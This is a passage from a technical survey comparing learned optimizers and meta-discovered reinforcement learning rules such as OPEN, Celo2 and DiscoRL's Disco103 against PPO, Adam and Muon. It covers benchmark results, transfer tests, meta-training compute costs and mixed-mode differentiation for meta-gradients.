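The learned optimizer was then tested on Brax's Ant task, although its meta-training had included no reinforcement learning. When PPO used the learned optimizer, the ant learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than when PPO used Adam at its default settings. When the learned optimizer was used with evolution strategies instead of PPO, the ant only learned to stand still.

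In another experiment, VeLO matched a tuned Adam when training a 200-million-parameter network to predict the next items in recorded play from 46 Atari games. This is supervised learning on fixed data, so VeLO's difficulty seems to come from how reinforcement learning generates its training signal, not from games or control tasks as such.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that VeLO also requires the total number of training steps in advance. This is awkward for anyone who decides when to stop by watching the agent's progress. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO performs poorly when a user extends a finished run.

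A recent test in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) confirms the weakness. With VeLO as the optimizer, PPO's returns levelled off far below those it reached with a tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. *Celo2* calls the tasks Atari, but it takes the environments and PPO settings from Lu and colleagues, who had used the simplified MinAtar games.

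### Optim4RL

Lan and colleagues meta-trained their own optimizer, Optim4RL, on reinforcement learning from the start. They made the search easier by fixing the general shape of the update to resemble Adam's:

Δθ = −α · m / √(v + ϵ)

Two small networks with memory compute m and v, which in Adam are running averages. Because m always has the sign of the current gradient, the learned optimizer can adjust the size of a step but never move against that gradient. Adam sometimes does so when its average still reflects older gradients. A version of the learned optimizer that used a simple linear formula instead failed on all four tasks in the study.

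The search used meta-gradients through four agent updates at a time. The researchers ran many agents in parallel and restarted them at staggered times so that the optimizer learned from every phase of training at once. This raised the final return from 5,038 to 6,421 on Ant and from 6,557 to 8,440 on Humanoid.

Optim4RL learned faster than Adam on Catch, a very simple game, and matched it on Ant. Lan and colleagues also meta-trained a version on six small gridworlds with the A2C algorithm, then used it with PPO in Brax, where it was competitive with Adam. That transfer is impressive, but it gives an engineer no reason to switch. Adam may also have done better with more tuning. The researchers took PPO's settings from Brax's example code, used a smaller value network and fewer minibatches to save memory, and describe no retuning of Adam afterwards.

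Goldie, Lu and colleagues used Optim4RL as a baseline in 2024. It did not consistently beat hand-designed optimizers, and in some environments meta-training made no progress. They had replaced meta-gradients with evolution strategies, and had set the learning rate to a tenth of Adam's because a proper search would have taken too much compute. Optim4RL might have done better with a more careful setup, but an optimizer that still needs compute-intensive learning-rate tuning is much less appealing.

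### OPEN's inputs and added noise

Goldie and colleagues called their own optimizer OPEN, for "Optimization for Plasticity, Exploration and Nonstationarity". For each parameter, it receives 19 numbers:

- the sign and the logarithm of the size of the gradient, and of six running averages with decay rates from 0.1 to 0.9999 (14 numbers)
- the parameter's current value
- the fraction of the whole training run completed
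- the fraction of the work on the current batch completed
- the dormancy of the neuron that the parameter feeds into
- the depth of the parameter's layer in the network

A small recurrent network turns these into three outputs, a, b and d. The first two determine the basic update:

u = 0.001 · a · exp(0.001 · b)

OPEN adds 0.001 · d · z for the policy network only, where z is a fresh random number from a normal distribution, so the optimizer controls how much noise each parameter receives. The noise stays in the parameters, so it makes the agent try different behaviour and can also revive a dormant neuron that no gradient reaches. OPEN then subtracts the average update across parameters, which keeps training stable, and moves each parameter by −u.

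Evolution strategies adjusted the network to maximise the agent's return at the end of training. This objective does not directly reward low dormancy or more exploration. To see which inputs mattered, the researchers removed each one in turn and meta-trained 17 optimizers without it on a shortened version of the game Breakout. Every removal lowered the final return, and removing dormancy lowered it drastically.

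The noise helped most in Deep Sea, an exploration test where the agent must choose "right" many times in a row, with a small penalty each time, to reach a large reward. An optimizer meta-trained on smaller versions did better on large ones if it could add noise. On small versions, the noise slightly reduced the return, probably because the agent kept exploring after it found the reward.

### OPEN against Adam

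Goldie and colleagues fixed PPO's settings and tuned Adam separately for each environment. They searched over the learning rate, both decay rates (β₁ and β₂) and whether the learning rate should fall to zero, with four runs per combination. The best learning rate was the highest allowed in Breakout and the lowest allowed in Freeway, so better values may lie outside the search range.

The first comparison trained a separate OPEN optimizer for each environment and measured final return over 16 runs. OPEN clearly beat Adam and all other baselines in Asterix, Breakout and Freeway. It was about level with Lion, an optimizer whose short formula came from an automated search over programs, in Space Invaders, and with the hand-designed optimizers on Ant. These are in-distribution results, and OPEN had far more opportunity than Adam to adapt to each task. The search for the Breakout optimizer, with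 64 candidates per generation, trained about 20,000 agents.

The second comparison used one OPEN optimizer for all four MinAtar games, while Adam kept separate settings for each. OPEN had the higher average score relative to Adam. It roughly doubled Adam's return in Asterix and also won in Breakout, but fell slightly short in Freeway and Space Invaders. The search had optimised this same kind of average, and games in which Adam was weak offered more room to raise it.

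OPEN's agents often lag behind early in training and overtake later. Its updates also take longer to compute, as these times for the complete set of 16 runs show:

| Environment | Adam | OPEN | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 105 s | 137 s | 185 s |
| Breakout | 53 s | 87 s | 135 s |
| Freeway | 91 s | 138 s | 190 s |
| Space Invaders | 58 s | 94 s | 145 s |
| Ant | 333 s | 453 s | 581 s |

OPEN took between 30% and 64% longer than Adam. The comparisons of return do not reflect this extra time because every optimizer received the same amount of experience. The extra time would matter less with a slow simulator, where the optimizer accounts for a smaller share of the total time.

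### Does OPEN transfer?

To test transfer, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on random gridworlds and tuned Adam on the same ones. OPEN then beat Adam in all six kinds of unfamiliar gridworld and with agents of every size tested. But Adam kept its original settings in these tests, whereas most engineers would retune it for a new problem.

In Craftax-Classic, a much richer survival game, OPEN did much better than Adam using the gridworld settings and marginally worse than Adam tuned for Craftax. The tuned agent also had different PPO settings, which gave it about 234,000 optimizer steps, against 47,000 for OPEN. Some of its narrow lead may therefore come from PPO's settings rather than from Adam. OPEN did well for an optimizer that needed no tuning in Craftax, but tuned Adam remained the best choice for someone able to do a few trial runs.

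In a 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues tested the published OPEN optimizer for MinAtar on its original games and on Brax robots, Craftax-Classic and a pole-balancing task. They concluded that it performed well but had overfitted. On the new environments, it did worse than an optimizer very similar to Adam that a language model had proposed, with a learning rate tuned for each environment.

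The same study shows that these searches can be fragile. A simpler optimizer that received only the parameter, its gradient and running averages failed to learn on Ant. In the 2024 study, a similar optimizer with a recurrent memory had roughly matched Adam there. The missing memory may explain the difference, but it may also be luck, because both studies meta-trained each of their main optimizers only once.

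### A one-line repair to Adam

Learned optimizers also have to compete with hand-designed improvements to Adam. Ellis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OPEN, proposed one called Adam-Rel. It resets Adam's step count t to zero whenever the learning problem changes, which in PPO happens at every new batch, but keeps the running averages.

The reset works through Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. At t = 1, Adam divides the gradient average by 0.1 and the average of squared gradients by 0.001. This multiplies the step by √0.001/0.1, or about 0.32, which cancels the 3.2-fold jump that follows a sudden rise in the gradient. If the gradient has not changed, the step is smaller than usual for a while, much as if the learning rate had fallen within each batch.

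With DQN, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance on ten Atari games, compared with 28.8% for Adam, after the researchers tuned each optimizer's learning rate. Erasing the running averages as well gave only 23.5%. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam on Atari and in Craftax-Classic.

OPEN could in principle learn the same behaviour, since one of its inputs is the progress through the current batch. Adam-Rel produces it with one changed line and no meta-training, which makes it a more demanding baseline than plain Adam. The first OPEN study could not include Adam-Rel because it appeared later.

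### Muon in reinforcement learning

Adam's strongest challenger is Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Adam treats every parameter separately, whereas Muon works on whole weight matrices. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ gives the strength of each one. It then replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so weak and strong directions contribute equally to the update. AdamW usually still updates parameters that don't form matrices.

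*On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants are now more common than AdamW among the most capable language models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer. This finding is mostly about pretraining, in which models learn to predict text.

In reinforcement learning the benefit is less certain. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to carry out simulated household tasks. They used variants of PPO that keep its clipping but estimate advantages by comparing several attempts at a task. With one of these methods, Muon raised the smallest model's success rate late in training from 29% to 55%.

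Much of that advantage depends on step size. Muon's updates were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the late gain disappeared when the researchers scaled them down to match. Raising AdamW's learning rate was not a reliable substitute, because at five times the baseline rate the small model lost nearly all its success. Muon seems to help by keeping large steps stable.

Tuning mattered more for the largest model. In one comparison, its success rate averaged over training was 79.2% with AdamW at the baseline learning rate, 85.3% with AdamW at three times that rate, and 85.6% with Muon. All three ended at about 94%. Comparing Muon only with the baseline AdamW setting would have overstated its advantage, because raising AdamW's learning rate gave almost the same gain.

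Developers have started to use Muon in this setting anyway. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using it in the reinforcement learning stage of training a language model, in a version that carries no running average from one batch to the next. The developers did not run a controlled comparison with AdamW, so their choice does not show that Muon gives better results.

### Celo2, a partly learned optimizer

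Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues built as a successor to VeLO that needs less compute, combines a learned rule with hand-designed methods. A tiny network proposes an update for each parameter of a weight matrix, and Muon's procedure then equalises the size of the matrix's update across directions. AdamW updates most of the other parameters. The user still chooses the learning rate. The researchers meta-trained the network in 4.5 GPU-hours, only on classifying 8×8-pixel images.

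In the PPO experiments where VeLO stagnated, Celo2 performed about as well as AdamW with a tuned learning rate. This is a large improvement on VeLO and shows that an optimizer meta-trained without any reinforcement learning can work there. But Celo2 also has a learning rate to tune, and it needs more memory (about five times the size of the agent's parameters, against three for Adam). Training also took about 1.3 times as long because of the step borrowed from Muon.

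It is also unclear how much the learned part contributes. On a language modelling task, Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in using the learned update instead of the running average. The final losses were 3.3564 and 3.3559.

Results for an even newer learned optimizer show how much the comparison depends on Adam's settings, although the benchmarks use language, vision and graph data. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) reports an average gain of 5.3% over Adam with default settings across 12 tasks. Tuning Adam for each task gained 2.9%, more than half as much, and the tuned Adam beat the learned optimizer on the one vision task.

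## Whole update rules discovered at large scale

LPO and OPEN each replace one part of the PPO-and-Adam setup and keep the rest, including the value function. A search for a whole update rule keeps far fewer of these hand-designed parts.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 DeepMind paper, made the first full attempt at learning a whole update rule. Its rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that processes a stretch of an agent's experience backwards, so its output for each step can depend on later steps. For each step, the network receives the reward, the discount factor, an end-of-episode marker, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's predictions y for the current and next states. Each prediction is a set of 30 numbers to which the designers assigned no meaning.

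The network returns a number π̂ and a target ŷ for the predictions. The agent then moves its parameters along

π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y · ∇ KL(y, ŷ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α_y sets the weight of the prediction part. An ordinary policy gradient has the advantage in the place of π̂. Nothing in the formula makes y useful. It affects the policy only if the search finds a network that bases π̂ on it.

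The researchers meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small gridworlds with objects to collect, plus chains in which the first action decides a reward many steps later. On most of them LPG beat A2C, an older relative of PPO that lacks the clip. A version with a hand-written value function was much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. They also found that y contained nearly all the information in value functions at several discount factors.

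The researchers then used LPG on full Atari games without further meta-training, although they still chose the agents' settings by hand. It exceeded human scores on 14 games, which is a lot for a rule learned in gridworlds, but scored below A2C overall. Atari performance improved as they added toy environments to the search, so they suggested that a larger set of environments might yield a general-purpose rule, which DiscoRL in effect tested.

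### How an agent learns under DiscoRL

DiscoRL keeps LPG's general plan but uses a richer agent and far harder environments. A single agent learns as follows:

1. For each state, the agent's network outputs a policy π and a vector of predictions y. For each possible action it outputs a further vector z. Neither y nor z has a preset meaning. The network also outputs action values q and an auxiliary policy prediction p, whose meanings people chose.
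2. The agent acts and stores short stretches of experience.
3. A second network, the meta-network, processes each stretch backwards, using the agent's outputs, the rewards and the episode endings. It returns targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
4. The agent takes an optimizer step that moves its outputs towards the targets.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a set of personal notes on the journal article about DiscoRL, gives the loss in step 4 in simplified form:

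L = average of [ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

D measures the difference between two distributions, in the style of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and L_aux trains q and p.

Unlike LPG, which returns one number for the action taken, DiscoRL returns a complete target policy. Suppose an agent's probabilities for three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If D is the divergence from the target to the policy, its gradient on each action's score before normalisation is the probability minus the target: −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A descent step raises the first action's score and lowers the others, and the gradient shrinks to zero as the policy reaches the target. If the first action's probability overshoots to 0.7, its gradient changes sign and the next step lowers its score. PPO's clip only stops pushing the policy further, whereas a target also pulls it back,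 much like the rollback that LPO's search found. This protection depends on the target, and nothing in the loss prevents the meta-network from setting one far from the current policy.

Disco103's meta-network has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's model card for a PyTorch port. Lu and colleagues reduced LPO's much smaller network to a formula, but nobody has done this for Disco103's.

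### How the search adjusts the rule

The meta-network begins with random weights, so at first it is useless as a learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues improve it using a large population of agents that share the meta-network, each in its own environment. After a window of updates, the researchers estimate how well the agents perform and use a meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network's weights φ. Because agents in many games contribute to that gradient, a change that helps only one game has less influence.

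Working out how an agent's new parameters depend on φ is the most computationally demanding step. Each agent update already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it produces second derivatives, and standard software stores many intermediate results to compute them. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient method. Second derivatives with respect to the agent's parameters form a symmetric matrix, so multiplying a vector by it from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right. Software can do the right-hand multiplication without storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. The change takes a few lines of code, and in the researchers' tests it cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%.

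DiscoRL used this technique along with several other ways of saving memory. These savings allow larger agents and let the meta-gradient cover a longer window of updates, but the window is still limited, so the bias towards quick gains remains.

The search discovered predictions that differ from a value function. Oh and colleagues report that these predictions carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy. According to the personal notes, altering later predictions strongly changes the current targets. The rule therefore bootstraps, building its targets partly from the agent's own later predictions, as hand-designed value learning does.

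### Results on seen and unseen games

Oh and colleagues ran the search twice. Disco57 came from the 57 standard Atari games. For Disco103 they added ProcGen, 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in 3D. The table combines their account of which environments each search included with the results in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*:

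| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Seen; 13.86, above earlier hand-designed rules | Seen; similar |
| ProcGen | Unseen; above published methods | Seen; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Seen; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (survival game) | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; about human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Unseen; third on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
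| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero |

The Atari figure is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few games with enormous scores cannot dominate it. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. On that scale, 13.86 is far above human performance.

The Atari result is also in-distribution, because the search optimised Disco57 on the same games. The ProcGen result is better evidence of how well the rule works as a general algorithm. NetHack differs even more from Atari, and Disco57 took third place there without the game-specific rewards or handmade subtasks that people often add. For Disco103, only the gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban show better transfer, because its search also included ProcGen and DMLab-30.

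MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it, was the strongest named competitor in these comparisons. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports that Disco103 surpassed PPO, among other algorithms, and achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari and ProcGen. Beating published scores is easier than beating a PPO retuned with equal effort, but Disco103 did well on three unseen benchmarks, which is a harder test than LPO or OPEN has passed.

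### What people still designed

Unlike LPG, DiscoRL uses a value function, q. Its training target comes from Retrace, a formula published in 2016. Asystemoffields lists advantages among the meta-network's inputs, so the discovered rule also uses a quantity central to PPO.

According to the documentation of *disco-torch*, the PyTorch port, any agent that uses Disco103 must produce a fixed set of five outputs. People also chose the agent's architecture, the measure D, the replay buffer (a store of past experience that the agent learns from repeatedly) and the procedure for the outer search. DiscoRL is thus a candidate to replace PPO's objective, but it still uses Adam as the optimizer, and the user must still choose Adam's learning rate.

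To test how much the discovered predictions contribute, Luo switched off the losses for y, z and p on Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Perfect play scores 1. On an 8×8 grid, the agent still scored 0.97 over the second half of training, compared with 0.99 for the full rule. On a 16×16 grid, it scored 0.05, compared with 0.96. The remaining hand-designed parts were enough only for the easiest version of the task. Since p is also hand-designed, the experiment does not isolate the contribution of y and z, but it does suggest that the search found something useful.

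### Disco103 and PPO on small tasks

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL*, the public code release, includes the trained weights of Disco103, so anyone can run the rule without paying for the search, which took 2,048 TPU cores and 60 hours. Luo used these weights in a PyTorch version, checked its calculations against the original code, and compared Disco103 with PPO, A2C and DQN on small tasks. DQN learns action values and usually picks the action with the highest one. The scores below are averages near the end of training from 18 runs each, scaled so that random play gets 0 and optimal play gets 1:

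| Task | Disco103 | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Catch without the end-of-episode signal | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Tracking a moving target, with no episodes | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Disco103 had a higher final score than PPO in all three tasks. Its lead was tiny on ordinary Catch, where PPO learned faster, passing Luo's threshold after about 14,000 steps compared with 22,000 for Disco103. The gaps were large when the task lacked the clear episodes for which people usually configure PPO and A2C. A2C recovered completely when Luo gave it an artificial end-of-episode signal every 29 steps, so its failure is better evidence of a missing signal than of a general weakness. DQN beat all the others in the tracking task.

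A longer comparison used Catch on a 24×24 grid, with 12 runs of 1.16 million steps. Disco103 finished at 0.974, A2C at 0.970, PPO at 0.908 and DQN at 0.884. Disco103 came within 10% of its own final score after 133,000 steps, while PPO took 245,000. Luo tried four learning rates for each baseline, and PPO did best with the rate already in use, so a bad learning rate does not explain the gap. The search did not cover PPO's other settings, such as the clip range, number of epochs and entropy bonus.

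Disco103's lead largely disappears on MinAtar. Luo ran Disco103, PPO with Adam, and PPO with OPEN for 464,000 steps on Breakout and Freeway, multiplying all rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. Each method had eight runs in each of these ten settings. Disco103 was not clearly better than PPO with Adam in any setting and was clearly worse in two, both on Freeway. With unscaled rewards, it was behind on Freeway and slightly ahead on Breakout, where the difference was smaller than the uncertainty.

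OPEN did no better, never clearly beating Adam and clearly losing in three of the ten comparisons, all with rewards multiplied by 10 or 100. Goldie and colleagues had found clear wins for OPEN on both games with game-specific optimizers. Luo's runs are short for MinAtar, though, which may have disadvantaged OPEN because it tends to overtake Adam late in training. Luo's three systems also used different networks, software and update schedules, so these results compare complete programs rather than just their learned parts.

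In Deep Sea, the exploration test from the OPEN study, Disco103, A2C and DQN each solved depth 12 in most runs, while PPO managed only depth 8. Disco103 therefore explored better than PPO, but still not well. In a separate trial at depth 14, it found the reward at least once in 6 of 15 runs, compared with 12 of 15 for A2C and 75 of 100 for an agent that acted at random for the same number of episodes. At depth 16, Disco103 never found the reward, while random play found it in 32 of 100 attempts. This is likely because each step towards the reward carries a penalty, and an agent that learns to avoid the penalty stops exploring.

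### How the comparisons depend on the set-up

Luo also reversed the meaning of the actions halfway through training to see how quickly each algorithm recovers. On Catch, Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from the size of DQN's replay buffer. Disco103's average score after the change was 0.52 higher when DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, most of them from before the change, and its own held 28,672. With buffers of equal size, DQN led by 0.09, and with its old experience deleted at the moment of the change, it led by 0.32.

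PPO keeps no replay buffer, so that explanation can't apply to it directly. On MinAtar's Breakout, Disco103's return fell from 9.8 before the reversal to 8.8 at the end, while PPO's ended at 5.3. This is one of the rule's clearest wins over PPO, although Luo did not retune PPO for a task that changes midway.

Disco103 is also sensitive to small implementation details. An earlier version of Luo's code had an off-by-one error in the hand-designed part of the algorithm, where it used a weight from the wrong time step to compute the Retrace target for q. With that error, Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 on the 24×24 grid. With the reference code's indexing, the two were about level. An engineer who gets poor results with Disco103 will therefore find it hard to tell whether the rule or the port caused them.

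The same doubt applies to the study's attempt at full Atari. All 30 runs on Pong were still near the lowest possible score after a million steps, even though Pong was one of the games used to discover the rule. In a check on 18 images, every neuron in the first layer of the agent's network was dormant. This suggests a fault in the visual network or its optimisation, so the result is weak evidence about the rule. But the failure resembles the trouble Lu and colleagues had when they moved Discovered Policy Optimisation to another simulator.

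### A memory that lasts the whole run

Disco103 has a recurrent memory that persists across agent updates throughout training. PPO has no equivalent, though Adam's running averages play a similar, simpler role. Luo mainly asked whether this memory helps.

On Catch, the memory mostly helps Disco103 handle rewards of different sizes. Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best way to play. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at all seven sizes tested. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that level only for factors of 1 and above. A2C did well at the normal size but failed at both 0.001 and 1,000. Engineers often rescale rewards by hand to avoid this problem, and Disco103 spares them some of that work. But the benefit varies by task. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, the memory extended the usable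 range by only a factor of ten. On MinAtar's Breakout, the rule worked at every size tested with or without its memory.

Luo then gave new agents a memory from an earlier run. When rewards were very small, agents scored 0.90 with a memory from a run with equally small rewards and 0.53 with one from a run with very large rewards. When Luo also prevented the unsuitable memory from changing, the score fell to 0.02. With large rewards, the origin of the memory made almost no difference. The memory is therefore useful as long as it can adjust, which it does in normal use.

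The same kind of test on OPEN gave a weaker result. Luo erased the optimizer's memory in two MinAtar games at three reward sizes, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear loss.

### Rebuilding the search with random games

Oh and colleagues found that the rule improved with the number and variety of environments, but people had to design all 103 of them. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether random neural networks could supply environments instead.

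Each of Gaspard's games has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and episodes of 128 steps. A network with random weights computes the next state from the current state and the action. A second random network picks a preferred action in each state, and a third scores the state that follows. The agent loses half a point whenever it doesn't take the preferred action, and gains or loses up to half a point according to the score. Many such games are trivial, so Gaspard kept only those in which two trained agents beat every policy that repeats one action or a fixed sequence. Sixteen of these games made up the training set.

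Gaspard then repeated DiscoRL's search from random weights, using 32 small agents at a time and well under a hundredth of the experience used for Disco57. The resulting rule outperformed the untrained one on all 26 games in the study: the 16 training games, four new random games and six designed by people. On the four new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN.

The human-designed games were harder. The table shows average returns from five agents per method after 4 million steps, where higher is better:

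| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN lost to DQN on all six tasks and to Disco103 on five. It was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, and the other two scored 19 and 34. The result still matters for judging how much hardware such research needs, because one person with eight shared graphics cards turned a randomly initialised network into a working, if mediocre, learning algorithm. Gaspard ran the search only once, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of too little variety in the games and too little meta-training.

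DQN, an algorithm from 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks, including two Atari games that had been used in the search for the rule. On Breakout, Disco103 was barely better than an untrained rule. These agents were small and received the contents of the game console's memory instead of images, and Gaspard used one learning rate for Disco103 throughout. In the published Atari evaluation, much larger agents learned from images for 200 million steps. Disco103 may need that scale to perform well, or it may need tuning like any other algorithm. Either way, its published Atari results don't guarantee good performance in a small project. Gaspard's study did not include PPO.

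### Other agents, robots and language models

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, when several agents learn together. The two algorithms responded differently to partners that adapt during training. The difference persisted across a 432-run sweep of learning rates and entropy settings, so the researchers attribute it to the discovered rule rather than to poor default settings. The searches that produced Disco57 and Disco103 gave each agent its own environment, so neither rule had been optimised for partners that change.

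All the evidence for DiscoRL comes from tasks with a short list of possible actions. Acrobot and LunarLander are physics problems, but Gaspard used versions in which the agent picks from a few fixed actions. No one appears to have published a test of Disco103 on robots with continuous movements or on training a language model. The forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule* cites language models as the reason for the PyTorch port but includes no results.

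The rule's design may be part of the obstacle. Disco103 requires separate predictions z, q and p for every possible action and sets a target for the whole policy. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a robot's joint can move by any amount within a range, and a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. Applying Disco103 to robots or language models would therefore require redesigning the agent's outputs and perhaps repeating the search. PPO needs only an advantage and the probability ratio for the action the agent took, which are available in all three cases.

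## What meta-training costs and when it pays

Anyone can use PPO without repeating the design work, which Schulman and colleagues finished in 2017. A learned method also requires a search, which has taken anywhere from a few hours on one GPU to millions of hours on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how often people use the result and how much they save each time.

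### The known bills

In the table below, the figures for LPO and LPO-Zero come from Lu and colleagues, those for OPEN from Goldie and colleagues, and those for DiscoRL's two rules from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. GREMLIN is Gaspard's small-scale version of DiscoRL's search.

| Search | Hardware and time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN, gridworlds | 7 GPU-days | 168 GPU-hours |
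| LPO | 4 V100 GPUs for 2 days | 192 GPU-hours |
| OPEN, one environment | 16 to 32 GPU-days | 384 to 768 GPU-hours |
| GREMLIN | 8 shared A5000 GPUs | 616 GPU-hours |
| OPEN, four MinAtar games | about 60 GPU-days | 1,440 GPU-hours |
| LPO-Zero | 350 TPUv4i chips for 2 days | 16,800 chip-hours |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 65,536 core-hours |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours | 122,880 core-hours |
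| VeLO | 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs for about 4 weeks | 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours |

Disco103's search covered 1.8 times as many environments as Disco57's and used 1.9 times as many core-hours. Each search used a little under 1,200 core-hours per environment.

Each figure in the table is the compute used by one successful search, which is less than the research behind it required. The whole OPEN study used about 2.1 GPU-years (18,400 GPU-hours), nearly 13 times the compute used to meta-train its optimizer for the four MinAtar games. Much of that went to meta-training rival optimizers, but the total excludes the preliminary experiments that shaped OPEN's design. Goldie and colleagues ran almost every search only once because of the compute required, so the failure rate is unknown. If half of all such searches failed, finding a working optimizer would take, on average, twice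 the compute shown in the table.

### Steps and hours are different currencies

LPO's search ran for 672 generations of 32 candidates, training an agent for 30 million steps with each candidate. The total was about 21,500 inner runs and 6.5 × 10¹¹ environment steps. LPO-Zero needed about 280,000 complete PPO runs, because each of its roughly 400 updates used 350 pairs of perturbations and each pair required two runs.

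Disco57 reached its best reported rule after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34 billion in all. LPO's search used 19 times as many steps, but the table shows Disco57 using about 340 times as many processor-hours.

One reason is the simulator, Brax, which runs 2,048 copies of a robot at once on the chip that trains the agent. Each agent receives a short list of numbers, whereas DiscoRL's agents learned from images, which require a much larger network.

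The learning method also affects how many steps a search completes per GPU-hour. GREMLIN's search completed only about 365,000, compared with 3.4 billion for LPO, even though Gaspard's agents also received short lists of numbers. Each GREMLIN batch combined 10 new stretches of experience with 86 old ones from the replay buffer, so the agents did far more learning per new step. The search also computed meta-gradients, and its GPU-hours include time spent synchronising machines and copying files.

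Even the units are inconsistent. An Atari agent usually makes one decision every four frames, and some researchers count those four frames as one step while others count them as four. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, and the GPUs in the OPEN study ranged from old gaming cards to recent data-centre models. Gaspard warns against comparing GREMLIN's GPU-hours with Disco103's core-hours for similar reasons. Ratios are most informative when both figures come from the same project, as with Disco57 and Disco103.

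According to the personal notes on DiscoRL, 600 million steps equal about three full experiments per Atari game. That makes the search look efficient, since people developing an algorithm by hand could easily run more than three. But each step of the search takes more compute than a step of ordinary training, because the search also has to differentiate through the agent's updates.

### How mixed-mode differentiation makes meta-gradients cheaper

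DiscoRL relied on mixed-mode differentiation, the technique of Kemaev and colleagues, to reduce the cost of those derivatives. Suppose an agent takes a plain gradient step on its loss L:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

To find out how the agent's later performance J depends on the algorithm, the software works backwards through the updates. At each one it already has v, the slope of J with respect to the new parameters θ′, and needs the slope with respect to the old parameters θ:

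v − α·vH

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. H would have a trillion entries for an agent with a million parameters, so the software computes the product vH without constructing H.

The usual way to compute the meta-gradient is to apply reverse-mode differentiation twice. Reverse mode works from a calculation's output back to its inputs and finds the derivatives for all parameters in one pass, but it has to store the calculation's intermediate results. Here the calculation already includes a backward pass, so there is a lot to store.

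Because H is symmetric, mixed-mode differentiation can compute Hv instead. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v. Forward-mode differentiation can compute this rate alongside the gradient and discard each intermediate result once the next is ready. A similar swap works for the derivatives that involve both θ and the algorithm's parameters φ.

Kemaev and colleagues tested the method on three meta-learning problems with language models, using 135 combinations of model size, batch size and other settings for each. In 80% of the combinations, the memory used for intermediate results fell by about three quarters. The median reduction in running time was 12%. The gradients are exact, so the search loses no accuracy.

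The software still stores the agent's parameters and Adam's running averages for every update in the window, so a longer window needs more memory. Oh and colleagues also used lower-precision arithmetic, moved parameters off the chip until they were needed, and recomputed some results instead of storing them. LPO's search needed none of this because it used evolution strategies.

### The break-even point

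A simple formula gives the number of training runs that would repay a search:

uses needed = C / ( c(s − o) )

C is the cost of meta-training and c is the cost of a normal training run. The saving s is the share of c that a user avoids because the agent reaches the same score in fewer steps. The overhead o is the extra cost of running the learned rule, also as a share of c.

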